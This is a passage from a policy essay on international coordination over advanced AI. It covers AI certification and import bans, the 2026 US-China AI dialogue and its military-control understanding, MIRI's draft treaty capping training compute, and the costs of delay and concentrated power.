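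This directly addresses regulatory arbitrage. A company that moved to a permissive country would lose its customers in certified ones, and the permissive country would have a reason to tighten its rules so that its companies could sell to those customers again. Because the organisation would judge enforcement as well as laws, it could in principle refuse a certificate to a country that had strict rules but no inspectors to enforce them.

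The import ban is the weak part, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer designed a pump with help from uncertified AI. For much the same reason, members of the Montreal Protocol gave up the idea of restricting goods made with CFCs. AI services sold over the internet would be easier to identify than goods designed with AI, and chips would be easier still, because few companies make the most advanced ones.

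Certification would also do little about unilateral deployment. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while its army used B. Punishing a large country would also be hard, because members would lose trade with it. Certification therefore suits the middle group of hazards and would at best be a supplement for the last one.

### An agreement between the United States and China

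An agreement between two parties can survive a much stronger temptation to break it than a universal one can, and the United States and China could use their markets to bring in other countries later. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

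Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, and said they would take place by November.

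On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US–China AI dialogue to cover both the incident channel and an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A report from Taiwan, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave the date of the next round as 27 November.

It is unclear whether that round took place, as there was no sign of a public report of it as of 4 December. The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a leaders' summit, not the technical exchange the White House had promised. Xi called there for coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

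The most specific result from Shenzhen was an understanding that a human must always be involved in launching a major military operation. Bessent announced it on television the next day. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations count as major.

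None of this yet amounts to deployment ordering. The incident channel could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but it would be used only after something had gone wrong. Shared testing methods might help both countries recognise a dangerous system, but neither has promised to hold one back. The military understanding limits one use of AI, but without a written text or inspections it would be hard to tell whether anyone had broken it.

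In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in Caixin, Abiri suggests that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to timing, because a shared requirement would work as an ordering, delaying release until developers had met a condition.

#### Rivalry during the talks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip restrictions, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders pledged more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

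These restrictions both help and hurt the chance of an agreement. If they work, fewer countries can run strong AI, so fewer have to show restraint. But they also give China a reason to suspect that any limit on AI is meant to keep it behind. China might welcome a limit that slowed the United States more than it slowed China, but the United States would have little reason to offer one.

Politics in Washington is another obstacle. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, although he also says it needs watching. That position leaves room for an incident channel, but almost certainly not for a treaty that would put foreign inspectors in American data centres.

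Extending a bilateral deal to other countries would also be difficult, because they would be accepting rules they had not helped to write and that might leave the United States and China ahead. The two could offer access to chips and AI services in return, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology. This would be worth more to a country that needs computing power than to one whose scientists can already build B without it.

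### A treaty to stop strong AI itself

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a far stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China stop the development of more capable AI until it can continue safely. People could keep using existing systems.

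The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, a limit that many existing models exceed. Developers would have to declare runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations and accept monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep the hardware at a declared site. Inspectors would track chips from the factory and check what their owners used them for.

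A fixed cap on computing, however, allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a training run at the cap in four years would produce a model that would need about 81 times as much computing today. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient or violations harder to detect. This ban is much more intrusive than counting chips, because such research may need only a few people and modest hardware, and it resembles ordinary computer science.

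The argument for accepting this is stronger if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right. Suppose strong AI would lead to ten separate inventions as dangerous as the nanobots, and that twenty countries would have to hold back each of them. For a 90% chance that no country uses any of them in a given year, each country's chance of using each one would have to stay below about 0.05%. If the countries instead made a single agreement on strong AI, each country's chance of breaking it could be ten times as high. They would also have to make the agreement before anyone knew what the ten inventions were.

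This comparison leaves out how strong AI could help with protection. It might invent a vaccine or secure the world's software, so stopping it would hold back A as well as B. Whether the treaty is a good ordering depends partly on which of the two would gain more from faster research. It also depends on whether people can keep strong AI under control, which MIRI doubts. If they can't, A will not arrive in time whatever the order.

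MIRI acknowledges that governments currently lack the political will for this treaty and that advances in AI could make it less effective. The draft would let members act against countries that refuse to comply, with force as a last resort. That threat is more credible against a small country than against a nuclear power. The treaty would also carry some risk of war, which should be weighed against the risk of the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

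### What coordination costs

The greatest harm from coordination may be that it delays the benefits of strong AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect fast progress to bring longer healthy lives and great material wealth, and they do not claim that it would be worse overall than the usual pace. Suppose strong AI would produce treatments that save a million lives a year, and an agreement delays them by five years. Five million people would die who could have been saved. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives on average if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than about one in 1,600. People who put that risk at 10% and people who put it at one in a million will reach opposite conclusions, and nobody yet has a good way to prove either group wrong.

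Coordination also tends to concentrate power. It is easier to maintain when fewer parties are capable of defecting, which could leave a handful of governments or companies in control of the most useful technology in the world. MacAskill and Moorhouse list takeover by whoever controls such AI among the main dangers, and want many parties, within and between countries, to keep access to it. That conflicts with a plan that relies on keeping the number of capable parties small. Narayanan and Kapoor object that limiting AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure, because a theft or mistake at one of them would matter much more.

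Coordination would require governments to give up some control over their own territory. Inspections of chemical plants are already a burden, and inspections of AI research could expose military secrets or a company's best ideas. A small country might have to adopt standards written elsewhere or lose its trade. If it thinks the agreement is unfair, it is more likely to cheat, so a more equal agreement may also be more reliable.

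Finally, if every country follows the same rules, countries can learn less from each other. Greece's supervised trial of mitochondrial replacement produced evidence that British and Spanish doctors could use, and a worldwide ban would have prevented the trial. An agreement could preserve some of this learning by letting one or two countries run supervised trials and setting the conditions under which others may begin. That would be reasonable for a treatment that endangers only volunteers, but not for a B that could harm everyone the first time someone tried it.
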